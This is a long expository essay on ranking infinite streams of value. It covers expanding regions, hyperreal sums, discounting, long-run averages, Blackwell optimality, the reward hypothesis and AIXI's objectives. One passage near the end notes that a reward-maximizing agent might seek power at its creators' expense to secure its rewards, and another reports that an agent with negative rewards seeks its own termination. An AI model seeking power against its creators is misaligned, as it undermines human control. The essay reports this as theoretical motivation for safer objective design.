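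The verdict can also depend on the shape of the expanding region. Imagine an infinite plane that is good within 20 degrees of either diagonal and equally bad everywhere else. A growing circle around the centre is 44 per cent good, so the plane counts as bad overall. A growing square with upright sides reaches further along the diagonals and is 53 per cent good, so the plane counts as good. One can argue for circles and spheres on the grounds that they favour no direction. But a sphere in space and time also needs a rate for converting seconds into metres, and nothing about value determines that rate.

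The rule can fail to rank two outcomes even when they differ only slightly. In one of Wilkinson's examples, a family that will celebrate Christmas at home forever moves to a new address, where every Christmas is just as happy as it would have been at the old one. If we count outward from the old home, each Christmas there is slightly closer than the corresponding one at the new home, so the total for the old address repeatedly moves ahead and then loses its lead. This happens even if the family moves by only a millimetre.

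Endless unpredictable effects are a more serious problem. Suppose a researcher can either finish a paper that will save some number of lives or watch television. Wilkinson models the later effects of this choice as an infinite series of independent random changes, with gains and losses equally likely. Finishing the paper starts ahead by the number of lives saved, but the random changes are certain to erase that lead again and again, however large it is. The rule would therefore not rank the two options, even if the paper saved a million lives.

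Wilkinson's remedy is to multiply the size of each lead by the distance over which it holds and add up the results, counting the first world's leads as positive and the second's as negative. The first world is better if this total grows without limit, and the two are equally good if it stays within fixed bounds.

This works in some cases. Suppose a queen can fix an annual holiday on either of two dates half a year apart. Every holiday is worth 1, except that the first would be worth 1.01 on the later date. The earlier date's running total is ahead by about 1 for half of each year and behind by 0.01 for the other half, so the earlier date ranks higher. Under this rule, the half-year delay counts as losing half a holiday.

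Wilkinson also claims that the weighted rule makes the two addresses equally good, because the periods in which the old one leads shrink quickly enough to have a finite total, but their total is infinite. If we start at the old home and the new one is a distance d away, the nth Christmas is at distance n from the starting point in the old home and about n + d²/2n in the new one. The leads therefore shrink in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without bound. The rule favours whichever address we start from, and gives a tie only if the starting point is equally far from both.

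Wilkinson's claim about random effects also fails, because the weighted total keeps changing sign. He argues that one world is certain to be better because the probability that the weighted total lies within any fixed bounds shrinks to zero. The same is true of the unweighted lead, which still keeps changing sign. For any stretch of time a hundred times as long as everything before it, the probability that the leads in that stretch outweigh the whole past in the opposite direction never falls below some fixed positive level. There are infinitely many such stretches, so reversals are certain to keep happening.

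Adding up value by position therefore doesn't let an agent compare saving lives with watching television. The agent can still prefer to save lives by comparing the chances that each act offers, as in the example of the two boxes, but then it doesn't need the order of space and time.

The abstract of *Population ethics in an infinite universe* argues for ranking worlds by their average utility over space and time instead.

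### What if observers disagree about distance?

A rule based on distance needs a fact about how far apart two events are. Wilkinson, in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, tests such a rule with a planet called Erid, where people with equally happy lives are born at regular intervals forever. A passing spacecraft can leave the planet alone or visit it and set it moving very slightly. The visit makes nobody better or worse off. But if we treat the undisturbed planet as at rest, the births on the moving one are further from any starting point, by a growing amount, so the rule implies that the visit makes the world worse.

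The inhabitants of the moving planet could equally well regard themselves as at rest, and then the rule implies that the visit makes the world better. No experiment can determine which planet is really at rest. In special relativity, observers in relative motion also disagree about lengths, durations and which events are simultaneous.

One response is to let the verdict depend on the observer's motion. An agent could then make an outcome better by speeding up, which Wilkinson finds absurd. Another response is to accept only verdicts that hold for every observer, but the rule then gives no verdict on a tiny push to a planet.

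Arntzenius discussed two ways of drawing regions that all observers agree on. One, which he credited to Cian Dorr, defines each region by a pair of points. The region contains everything that can receive a signal from the earlier point and send one to the later point. All observers draw the same region for a given pair, but there is no neutral way to choose the pairs.

The other uses the *spacetime interval*, which is the square of the distance in space minus the square of the distance in time, in units that make the speed of light 1. All observers agree on its value. However, the region within a fixed interval of a starting point extends infinitely far along the paths of light rays, so it can contain infinite value.

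Wilkinson keeps the interval but starts from points in the agent's past. The outcomes of an agent's acts differ only in the part of the universe that the agent can still affect, and each region includes only a finite volume of that part, so the difference in value within each region is finite. One world is better if at least one starting point gives it a lasting lead and none gives a lasting lead to the other world. By this rule, the two versions of Erid are equally good.

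Wilkinson acknowledges that the rule as stated is sometimes intransitive, and he proposes to correct this by weighting leads as before. He also expects a version of the rule to work in most realistic cases of curved spacetime, where gravity changes how one measures the interval, but this is a conjecture. Even if it is right, it shows only that observers can agree on which regions to use, not why value should be added up in that order.

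### Keeping the sum and changing the numbers

Ord returns to the plain sum but expresses it using the *hyperreal numbers*, which include the real numbers, infinite numbers larger than all of them, and positive infinitesimals smaller than any positive real number. Ord suggested this approach to Bostrom in 2004. Marcus Pivato explored it in a 2008 working paper, and it appeared in Bostrom's 2011 article on infinite ethics.

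Each hyperreal number is defined by an infinite sequence of real numbers. The sequence (5, 5, 5, ...) defines 5, and (1, 2, 3, ...) defines an infinite number called ω. Arithmetic works term by term, so ω - 1 = (0, 1, 2, ...) and 2ω = (2, 4, 6, ...). The sequence (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) defines the infinitesimal 1/ω.

The value of a stream is the hyperreal that its running totals define. The running totals of A = (1, 1, 1, ...) are 1, 2, 3, ..., so A has the value ω. B = (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) has the value ω - 1, and E = (2, 2, 2, 2, ...) has the value 2ω. These values rank E above A and A above B, as one would hope, and they also give the size of each difference.

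Two sequences define the same number if they agree at a *large* set of places, and one sequence defines a greater number than another if its terms are greater at a large set of places. Any set that leaves out only finitely many places is large, so changing the first million terms of a sequence doesn't change the number it defines. But this doesn't determine which number (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) defines. The sequence agrees with 1 at the odd places and with 0 at the even places, and each of these sets leaves out infinitely many places.

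A free *ultrafilter* settles all such cases by specifying which sets are large. It has to follow these rules:

- A set that leaves out only finitely many places is large.
- For any set of places, either the set or its complement is large, but not both.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- The places that two large sets have in common form a large set.

Many ultrafilters satisfy these rules. The sequence (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) equals 1 under those that make the odd places large and 0 under those that make the even places large. This sequence is C's lead over D in the first table, so C is better than D by 1 under the first kind of ultrafilter, and the two are equally good under the second.

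| Stream | Running totals | Value if the odd places are large | Value if the even places are large |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, ... | ω | ω |
| B | 0, 1, 2, 3, ... | ω - 1 | ω - 1 |
| C | 1, 1, 2, 2, ... | (ω + 1)/2 | ω/2 |
| D | 0, 1, 1, 2, ... | (ω - 1)/2 | ω/2 |
| E | 2, 4, 6, 8, ... | 2ω | 2ω |
| F | 0, 0, 1, 1, ... | (ω - 1)/2 | ω/2 - 1 |

The stream F = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is always worse than C by 1, as it should be, since it is C without its first 1. D is as good as F if the set of odd places is large, and as good as C if the set of even places is large. These two cases correspond to the two sets of swaps that seemed equally acceptable but couldn't both leave a stream equally good under strong Pareto. Which case holds depends on the ultrafilter, and nothing about the streams favours either choice.

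For other streams, much more depends on the ultrafilter. The running total of (1, -2, 3, -4, ...) is positive at the odd places and negative at the even ones. The stream therefore has the infinitely good value (ω + 1)/2 if the set of odd places is large, and the infinitely bad value -ω/2 if the set of even places is large.

### Which verdicts hold on every ultrafilter?

Ord considers several ways of dealing with this dependence. One is to call a sum undefined whenever its value depends on the ultrafilter. Another is to adopt a particular ultrafilter, which gives every stream a value and produces a complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity. But nobody can fully specify an ultrafilter, so this ranking is as non-constructive as any other complete ranking that satisfies both conditions.

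Ord prefers to treat a claim as definitely true if it holds on every ultrafilter, definitely false if it holds on none, and indeterminate otherwise. It is then indeterminate whether (1, -2, 3, -4, ...) is better than a stream of zeros. But adding 7 to one entry of the first stream definitely makes that stream better by 7.

He also suggests one might average over the ultrafilters. If half of them counted the odd places as large, the average value of (1, -2, 3, -4, ...) would be 1/4, which several older methods for summing divergent series also give. C would be better than D by 1/2, the same lead as under a discount rate that shrinks towards zero. However, Ord says a suitable average is hard to define, and he leaves the idea as a possibility.

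Ord finds that counting only the verdicts that hold on every ultrafilter gives exactly the overtaking ranking. If one stream's running total is higher from some place onwards, it is higher at all but finitely many places, and those places form a large set on every ultrafilter. If there is no such place, the stream's total is not higher at infinitely many places, and the set of those places is large on some ultrafilter.

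C is at least as good as D on every ultrafilter and better on some. If we count this as enough to make C better, we get the catching-up ranking instead.

So hyperreal numbers don't supply any missing comparisons unless we adopt a particular ultrafilter. Ord accepts this and says that overtaking is probably simpler for anyone who only wants a ranking. He uses numbers because they also give differences and ratios between values, which an agent may need when comparing uncertain prospects.

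One of Ord's examples uses a 1979 proposal by the physicist Freeman Dyson that a civilisation with a finite supply of energy could have infinitely many years of experience by hibernating for exponentially longer periods between fixed periods of activity. Ord estimates that the value of such a future may be only about the logarithm of ω, which is infinite but an infinitesimal fraction of ω, although people usually assume that it would be as valuable as a future without hibernation. Overtaking would rank the two futures in the same order but would not measure how far apart they are.

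### Why does a delay lower the value?

Putting a period with utility 0 before the stream (1, 2, 3, ...) gives (0, 1, 2, 3, ...) and lowers the hyperreal value by ω. The running totals change from (1, 3, 6, ...) to (0, 1, 3, ...), so they fall by (1, 2, 3, ...), which is the sequence that represents ω.

Ord points out that this apparent bias against later benefits follows from Pareto. Taking 1 away from every period would produce the same stream and make every period worse, so even weak Pareto ranks it lower. The stream is the same whether somebody delayed the benefits or reduced them, so a rule based only on streams has to treat both cases alike.

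The loss from delay depends on the stream. Delaying A by one step gives B, which is worse by 1. Delaying (1, 1/2, 1/4, ...) by one step makes it worse by only an infinitesimal amount, because the difference between the running totals shrinks towards zero.

Ord's explanation holds only if times are the locations of value. If the same people live one step later with the same utilities, a stream with one entry per person doesn't change, and Pareto over persons gives no reason to count the delay as a loss. Someone who thinks benefits matter only because of the people who receive them should see the loss of ω as evidence against using times as locations.

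### Other limits of the hyperreal method

Ord's method has the same difficulty with space as the use of growing regions, because it adds up value inside a sphere or cube that grows around an origin. If value has the same density everywhere, he can correct for the shape by dividing by the volume of a sphere or cube of radius 1. This correction doesn't help with the plane that is good near its diagonals, where the shape determines whether the total is positive or negative. The method also needs a privileged origin, which space doesn't seem to have. Ord concludes that his theory needs substantial further development before it could work in a physically realistic universe.

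He doesn't see how to apply it to an infinite set of people without using their positions. This matters for his claim that a universe where 99 per cent of the people on each planet are happy is infinitely better than one where 99 per cent are miserable. The claim is plainly right if we compare the universes planet by planet. But if the same people live in both, the second could come out better when we compare person by person, as with Balmy and Blustery.

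Ord also lists several problems with the mathematics. One is that when time is continuous, the method uses the running total only at whole-number times. Suppose a life contains pleasure in the first half of every year and equally intense pain in the second half. The running total is 0 at the end of each year, so the life's value is 0, although the total is above 0 at all other times. If we took the total in the middle of each year instead, the same life would have a positive value.

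It is also unclear why a sum should stop at ω. Stopping at ω/2 would also include every finite time, and there is no smallest infinite hyperreal at which to stop. Ord suggests that ω might be a conventional unit, like the platinum rod that once defined the metre. A similar question arises when a quantity grows without bound near a particular point. Ord stops the sum at a distance of 1/ω from the point, but has no firm reason for choosing that distance.

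The last problem is that the method turns streams of ordinary numbers into infinite values, but gives no rule for adding up a stream of infinite values. Suppose a world contains infinitely many places with utility 1 at every time, so that its value at each time is ω. Multiplying by the number of times, which is also ω, suggests a total of ω². But the stream (1, 3, 5, ...) has the same total, since its running totals are 1, 4, 9, .... This stream is worse at every time, because each of its values is finite. Ord's tentative solution is to add up value inside a region that grows through space and time together. After n steps, this region contains n places at each of n times, with a total of n², so the two worlds still get the same value. The solution therefore violates even weak Pareto over times.

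## What do discounting and averaging give up?

Engineers who build learning machines usually avoid totals that grow without bound by reducing each stream to a single finite number. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from experience which policy earns more reward. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of a mobile robot that has to dock at a station. The robot's reward at each step decreases with its distance from the station, its speed and its acceleration. Its motion is partly random, so the agent judges a policy by its expected reward. If the task ends, the agent can add up the rewards. For a task without end, the two standard objectives are the discounted sum and the long-run average.

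### The discounted sum

For rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the discounted sum is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + ...

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the rewards are bounded, their discounted sum is finite, because the weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 - γ).

| Stream | Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) | 10 | 100 | 1 |
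| B = (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) | 9 | 99 | 1 |
| C = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) | 5.26 | 50.25 | 1/2 |
| D = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) | 4.74 | 49.75 | 1/2 |
| E = (2, 2, 2, 2, ...) | 20 | 200 | 2 |

The discounted sum satisfies strong Pareto because every weight is positive, so every gain raises the total. But it breaks finite anonymity, as the earlier example with B showed.

Discounting also makes the value of a policy easier to calculate. The value of a situation is the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the situation that follows. An agent that knows how its surroundings work can start with any guess about these values and repeatedly recalculate each one from the others. Lee shows that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so if γ is 0.9, the error falls to less than a tenth of its original size in 22 rounds. This guarantee assumes exact calculation, so it may fail for a complicated robot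 that can only approximate the values.

Discounting makes an agent short-sighted. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has only about 0.004 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, measures this with an *effective horizon*, the number of steps after which at most half of the total weight remains. The horizon is 7 steps at a factor of 0.9 and 69 steps at 0.99. Whatever the factor, some tasks need a longer horizon. For example, Hutter notes that looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

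An agent that instead looks a fixed number of steps ahead and counts them all equally may keep changing its plan. In the earlier problem, where stopping at step n earns n/(n+1), an agent that looks two steps ahead always plans to stop at the next step, so it never stops. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 plans from the start to stop at step 3, and does so.

An agent can also avoid such changes of mind without a constant discount factor. Hutter recommends giving step k the weight 1/(k(k+1)), so the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. At step k the effective horizon is k steps, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. It still sticks to its plans because the weight of each step is fixed in advance.

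### Why Koopmans's axioms lead to discounting

The economist Tjalling Koopmans wanted to know whether impatience has to be an assumption. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that simple axioms about how to value an endless stream of consumption already imply it, at least for broad classes of streams. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give a cleaner version. They start with a complete ranking and add these conditions:

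- **Sensitivity.** Changing the first entry sometimes matters.
- **Tradeoff independence.** How one trades the first entry off against the second doesn't depend on later entries.
- **Stationarity.** Deleting a shared first entry never changes how two streams compare.
- **Continuity.** Small changes never cause a jump in the ranking of streams that are constant from some place onwards.

Two further conditions keep the values finite. Every stream must be exactly as good as some constant stream, and outcomes far enough in the future must not matter much. Bleichrodt and colleagues prove that a ranking meets all these conditions if and only if it comes from a discounted sum of utilities with a constant factor below 1. Koopmans had applied his axioms to every possible stream, which unintentionally forced utility to be bounded. The two extra conditions allow utility to be unbounded.

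Stationarity is why the discount factor is constant. Suppose a ranking adds up the generations' utilities, each multiplied by a positive weight. If deleting a first entry that two streams share never changes how they rank, the weights on generations 2, 3, 4, ... must be in the same proportions as those on generations 1, 2, 3, ..., so each weight is the same multiple of the one before. Hutter's weights violate stationarity. They rank (1, 0, 0, ...) above (0, 2.5, 0, ...), but putting a 0 in front of both streams reverses the order.

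Continuity accounts for the impatience. Compare (2, c, c, c, ...) with A = (1, 1, 1, ...). When c is 1, the first stream is better because the first generation gains. By continuity, it must still be better when c is slightly below 1, so the gain to one generation must outweigh a tiny loss to each of infinitely many others. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first stream is better whenever c is above 8/9. If all generations had equal weight, the gain could not outweigh the losses for any c below 1, because the losses would add up to infinity.

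So anyone who rejects impatience can drop continuity, which is also a possible response to Diamond's theorem. Overtaking, for example, ranks A above (2, c, c, c, ...) for every c below 1, however close.

### Is it wrong to discount welfare?

Ramsey's moral objection to discounting welfare applies even when the discount factor is close to 1. With a factor of 0.99 a year, one death today counts as much as about 23,000 deaths a thousand years from now. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal studied an economy that depends on an exhaustible resource. Maximising the discounted sum there can leave distant generations badly off at any positive discount rate, even when well-being could be kept from ever declining.

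One reply is that later generations will probably be richer, so an extra pound will benefit them less. This is a reason to discount pounds but not welfare, since the welfare figures already include that smaller benefit.

The risk of extinction is a better reason to discount, and Ramsey's objection does not rule it out. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that everything ends, the expected total of future welfare is exactly the discounted sum with a factor of 0.99. But then the factor has to match the actual risk, so nobody can choose it for convenience. If the risk is uncertain, the expected total may be infinite again, as in the earlier example with a risk between 0 and 1 per cent.

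Others defend discounting because, without it, the present generation would have to save most of its income, as Ramsey's calculation showed. Limiting how much anyone must sacrifice for others would also protect the present generation, but without implying that future people's happiness is worth less.

The moral objection to discounting applies when the rewards stand for the welfare of people at different times. It doesn't apply to the docking robot, because its rewards measure how well it docks and nobody loses out if discounting favors docking sooner.

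### The long-run average

The average reward is the limit of the mean of the first m rewards as m grows. It treats all times alike, so it satisfies finite anonymity.

But averaging breaks strong Pareto, since A and B tie. Hutter notes that no finite beginning affects the average. A million years of misery followed by endless happiness therefore ties with happiness throughout. Even weak Pareto fails if there are infinitely many utility levels. The stream (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ...) is better than a stream of zeros at every time, but both average 0.

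Some streams also have no long-run average. One of Hutter's examples starts with a single 1, then two 0s, four 1s and eight 0s, with each run twice as long as the last. The running average is 1/3 after each run of zeros and close to 2/3 after each later run of ones, so it never converges.

The earlier fallback, the lowest value to which the average keeps returning, gives 1/3 here, but it scores gambles inconsistently. Swapping 0s and 1s throughout the stream produces a new stream that also scores 1/3. Suppose a fair coin toss decides between the two streams. If we score each stream first and then average over the coin, the toss scores 1/3. If we average over the coin first, the expected reward is 1/2 at every step, so the toss scores 1/2.

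Marcus Pivato's *Population ethics in an infinite universe* (2022) applies the same idea to space and time by averaging utility over larger and larger regions. This avoids some of the trouble that growing regions caused for totals. If utility is bounded, moving the starting point by a metre doesn't change the limiting average, because the share of the region that this adds or removes shrinks towards zero as the region grows. The family moving house by a millimetre now ranks equal to the family staying put, as it should. But saving a billion lives in an infinite universe also ranks equal to not saving them, which is the paralysis that Bostrom described.

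### Blackwell optimality

An agent that cares about the long run may want to discount as little as possible without choosing a particular factor. In 1962, the statistician David Blackwell proposed looking for a policy that is best for every discount factor close enough to 1. Such a policy is called *Blackwell optimal*.

Suppose an agent has to choose between (3, 0, 0, 0, ...) and B = (0, 1, 1, 1, ...). The first stream is worth 3 at every discount factor γ, and B is worth γ/(1 - γ). The first is better when γ is below 0.75, they are equally good at 0.75, and B is better at every higher discount factor. Choosing B is therefore Blackwell optimal.

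A Blackwell optimal policy exists whenever there are finitely many situations and actions. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, outline the usual proof:

- At any given discount factor, some *stationary* policy is best, meaning one whose action depends only on the current situation. There are finitely many of these.
- The value of each stationary policy is a fraction with a polynomial in γ above and below the line, like γ/(1 - γ).
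- Two such fractions are either equal everywhere or equal at only finitely many values of γ, so there is a last value below 1 at which any two policies change order.

Above the highest of these values, the order of the policies stays the same, and the top policy is Blackwell optimal. It also has the best long-run average.

The proof fails when there are infinitely many situations, and Pitera and Stettner point out that there may then be no policy that is best for all discount factors close to 1. In the stopping problem, it is best to stop at step 3 when the factor is 0.9 and at step 31 when it is 0.999. The best step keeps getting later as the factor approaches 1, so this problem has no such policy.

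Blackwell's test also breaks ties that the long-run average leaves. C has a discounted value of 1/(1 - γ²) and D has γ times that, so C leads by 1/(1 + γ). This lead is positive for every discount factor, so Blackwell's test ranks C above D. It also ranks A above B, because A always leads by 1.

But Blackwell's test doesn't restore impartiality. If we swap the first two entries of B, the new stream leads by 1 - γ. This lead shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1, but it is positive at every factor below 1, so the test ranks the new stream higher and breaks finite anonymity. The test also ranks (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, ...) above (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, ...), which catching-up can't compare. The lead here is (1 - γ)/(1 + γ²), which also shrinks towards zero, so the ranking depends entirely on a preference for earlier rewards.

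For some purposes that preference is the reason to use discounting. Language models that solve problems by writing out their reasoning often write more than they need to. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) give a model a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and discount that reward once for each *token*, or piece of text, in the reasoning before the answer. They don't need discounting to keep the total finite, because the reasoning has a maximum length. They prove that a Blackwell optimal policy has the highest possible chance of a correct answer and that, among policies with that chance, its successful attempts are the shortest on average.

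The factor has to be very close to 1 for this to work. Suppose one policy is right 90 per cent of the time and always uses 1,000 tokens, while another is right 89 per cent of the time and always uses 500. The more accurate policy has the higher discounted value only if the factor is above about 0.99998. At 0.999, the less accurate policy has a much higher value. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a factor close enough to 1 exists for any finite set of policies and problems. They also report that, on several sets of mathematics problems, discounting made answers much shorter with no loss of accuracy.

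Blackwell's result depends on judging policies by expected reward. It doesn't carry over directly to the objectives that Pitera and Stettner study, which also take account of risk. Discounting makes later rewards smaller, and an agent with such an objective is less sensitive to risk when the stakes are small. It may therefore act cautiously at first and take more risks later in the same situation, so its best policy need not be stationary. A weaker result still holds if the discount factor is high enough. The rule the agent follows at a given step is then best for the long-run average when the agent uses it at every step.

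### When do the two objectives agree?

Hutter compares discounting and averaging by keeping the discount weights fixed and moving the starting point. At step k, he adds up the discounted rewards from that step onwards and divides by the total remaining weight, which makes the result comparable with an average. He then lets k grow. He proves that, for every stream of bounded rewards, the limit of this discounted value equals the long-run average if both exist and the weights never increase from one step to the next.

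The long-run average can converge when the discounted value from later and later steps does not, and the reverse is also possible. The long-run average of C is 1/2, but with a constant discount factor of 0.9, its discounted value alternates between 0.526 from odd steps and 0.474 from even steps. The swings are larger for a stream with one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. Its average is also 1/2, but as the runs get longer, an agent with a constant discount factor that is starting a run gives nearly all the weight to that run, so its discounted value keeps swinging between values close to 0 and 1.

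Whether the average and the limit of the discounted value exist together depends on how fast the agent's horizon grows. If the horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, the discounted value has a limit whenever the average exists, because the agent looks across more and more runs. If it grows at most in proportion to age, the average exists whenever the discounted value has a limit. Hutter's weights 1/(k(k+1)) meet both conditions, so with them either both limits exist or neither does.

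Maximising the two objectives can still lead an agent to different choices. At a discount factor of 0.5, an agent prefers (3, 0, 0, 0, ...) to B, although B has the higher average. The theorem still holds because the objectives agree about each stream in the limit, and the first stream's discounted value from later steps is 0, like its average. But the agent chooses at step 1, where the discounted value includes the 3. Changing finitely many initial outcomes also doesn't affect either limit, so neither satisfies strong Pareto.

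### Which goals can a reward express?

Both objectives take the rewards as given. Sutton's reward hypothesis is the stronger claim that every goal amounts to maximising a sum of rewards. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what a goal must be like for this to be true. They treat a goal as a ranking of gambles over finite histories, where a history is a sequence of *transitions* and each transition is an observation followed by an action. The ranking must satisfy five axioms:

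1. **Completeness.** The ranking compares every pair of gambles.
2. **Transitivity.** This means the same for gambles as for streams.
3. **Independence.** Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change how they compare.
4. **Continuity.** If one gamble ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it. (This is about probabilities, whereas Koopmans's continuity is about streams.)
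5. **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same transition in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that transition.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility, and they guarantee that each history has a numerical utility. One could then define the reward for a transition as the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. But the agent might have to remember its entire past to work out this reward. The fifth axiom makes the reward depend only on the latest transition.

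The proof starts by giving the empty history a utility of 0 and defining the reward for a transition as the utility of a history containing only that transition. The utilities of any history h and the empty history then differ by the utility of h. By the fifth axiom, putting the same transition in front of both multiplies this difference by γ. The utility of the transition followed by h is therefore the transition's reward plus γ times the utility of h. Repeating this for each transition in h gives a discounted sum, except that the factor may vary from one transition to the next.

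Some reasonable goals break the axioms. Suppose a robot wants to visit whichever of two rooms it didn't visit last time. The better continuation depends on its first visit, and no discount factor from 0 to 1 can reverse a preference. Including the last visit in what the designer observes can repair this. It is harder to repair a goal with a limit, such as producing as much as possible while keeping expected damage below some level. A plan that breaks the limit is worse than a modest plan that respects it. But mixing each with the same very safe plan may bring both within the limit, and then the mixture with more output is better. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues conclude that such goals fall outside the hypothesis, though someone who cares about limits could equally take the violation as evidence against the hypothesis.

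None of the five axioms applies to endless experience. Bowling and colleagues cover it with a separate assumption that one policy is at least as good as another if, at every step from some point on, its gamble over the histories up to that step is at least as good as the other's. They call this one simple option among several, and mention the computer scientist Silviu Pitis's axiom of countable transitivity as an alternative.

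When the factor is always 1, this assumption is the catching-up rule applied to expected running totals. It ranks C above D, and it agrees with the long-run average whenever one policy has a higher average than the other. But like catching-up, it doesn't rank two policies whose expected totals keep overtaking each other, even though the ranking of gambles over finite histories is complete.

The assumption also explains why Bowling and colleagues can allow a discount factor of 1 when Koopmans couldn't. Koopmans applied continuity to endless streams, which rules out equal weights. The axioms of Bowling and colleagues cover only finite histories, for which a sum with equal weights is always finite. Their fifth axiom is still closely related to stationarity. They prove that, given the other four axioms, the fifth is equivalent to requiring that a shared first transition never changes how two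 continuations compare, except that this requirement would also allow a factor above 1.

The table compares the criteria on bounded streams. All five break permutation invariance.

| Criterion | Strong Pareto | Finite anonymity | Compares every pair | Stationarity | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, constant factor | kept | broken | yes | kept | C is better |
| Discounted sum, Hutter's weights | kept | broken | yes | broken | C is better |
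| Long-run average | broken | kept | no, since some streams have no average | kept | equally good |
| Blackwell's test | kept | broken | only in finite decision problems | kept | C is better |
| Catching-up, as in Bowling and colleagues with a factor of 1 | kept | kept | no | kept | C is better |

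## Does an objective that ranks every stream always leave a best policy?

In the earlier stopping problem, an agent gets a reward of n/(n+1) if it stops at step n and nothing if it never stops, so without discounting it has no best policy. Hutter described a problem of this kind in 2006. Wyeth and Hutter use a version where stopping at step t gives 1 - 1/t, so the same rewards come one step later.

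Every stream that the agent can produce has at most one nonzero entry, so its sum is finite. The agent can therefore rank all its options by their sums, but for any option there is always a better one. On these streams, ranking by the sum satisfies both strong Pareto and full anonymity, so the lack of a best option does not come from the conflict between Pareto and impartiality.

Hutter approached the problem through finite lifetimes. An agent that knows it will run for exactly m steps should stop at step m, which earns it about 0.999999 when m is a million. As the lifetime grows, the best policy waits longer to stop, and in the limit it never stops and earns nothing. Taking the limit of the best policies for longer and longer finite versions of an endless task can therefore produce the worst policy for that task.

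### Giving AIXI other goals

Wyeth and Hutter studied the question for AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its environment and considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. It favours simpler environments, halving an environment's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that generates it, so one with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024. It then shifts weight towards the environments that best predict its observations, and follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but it is a precise model of an agent that can learn any computable environment.

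An agent that maximizes the sum of its rewards might seek power at its creators' expense to secure those rewards, whatever rewards they chose. Wyeth and Hutter therefore replace the sum with a utility function over histories, where a history is the whole record of the agent's actions and observations. A designer could then specify the goal directly, without needing the environment to supply rewards. They use the stopping problem to warn that such a function can be well defined and still have no best policy. To avoid this, they require the function to be continuous, which means that histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility.

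### Why continuity guarantees a best policy

The proof adapts one for discounted rewards in *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011). The proof assumes the agent has finitely many actions and observations at each step, so there are only finitely many ways to behave in the first n steps.

We can make an endless list of policies whose values get as close as possible to the highest value that policies can approach. Infinitely many of them must take the same first action, so we keep those and discard the rest. Infinitely many of these must respond in the same way to every possible first observation, so we keep those, and so on. The choices that survive every round make up a *limit policy*, and for any number of steps, the list contains policies that agree with it for that long. Every endless list of policies has such a limit policy. This property of the set of policies is called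 *compactness*, and it doesn't depend on the objective.

Policies that agree for a long time produce the same histories for a long time, so by continuity their expected utilities are close. The limit policy must then have the value that the list was approaching, which makes it a best policy.

In the stopping problem, the list is "stop at step 1", "stop at step 2" and so on. At any given step, all but finitely many of these policies wait, so the limit policy never stops. The values of these policies approach 1, but the limit policy earns 0.

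Both conditions matter. Suppose an agent names a whole number n once and earns n/(n+1). This objective is continuous because the first action determines the payoff. But the agent has infinitely many actions, and a larger number always earns more, so there is no best number.

Lattimore and Hutter also claim to cover undiscounted rewards, as long as the expected remaining reward shrinks to zero under every policy. This condition is too weak, because the stopping problem meets it. An agent that stops earns nothing afterwards, and an agent that never stops never earns anything. The proof needs a stronger condition, that the remaining reward shrinks at the same rate under all policies, so that for any margin there is a step after which no policy has more than that margin left to earn. The stopping problem doesn't meet this condition, because a policy of stopping at step 1,001 still has its whole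 reward to come after step 1,000. A discounted sum of bounded rewards always meets the stronger condition.

### Histories that end

Some programs that AIXI considers eventually stop producing observations, and no algorithm can find and remove them all. AIXI's probabilities for the next observation may therefore add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, the agent needs some way to interpret the missing 0.1.

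When an environment model's probabilities for what comes next sum to less than 1, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, treat the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies. They prove that the agent then behaves as if death led to a state with a reward of 0 forever. If all rewards are positive, an agent that knows its environment avoids actions that lead to certain death. If the same amount is subtracted from every reward so that all of them become negative, the same agent seeks death, because 0 is better than anything it could get by staying alive.

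Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a chance of death. They suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next. The agent then considers every way of spreading the missing probability over endless continuations, and values each policy at the lowest expected utility any of them gives.

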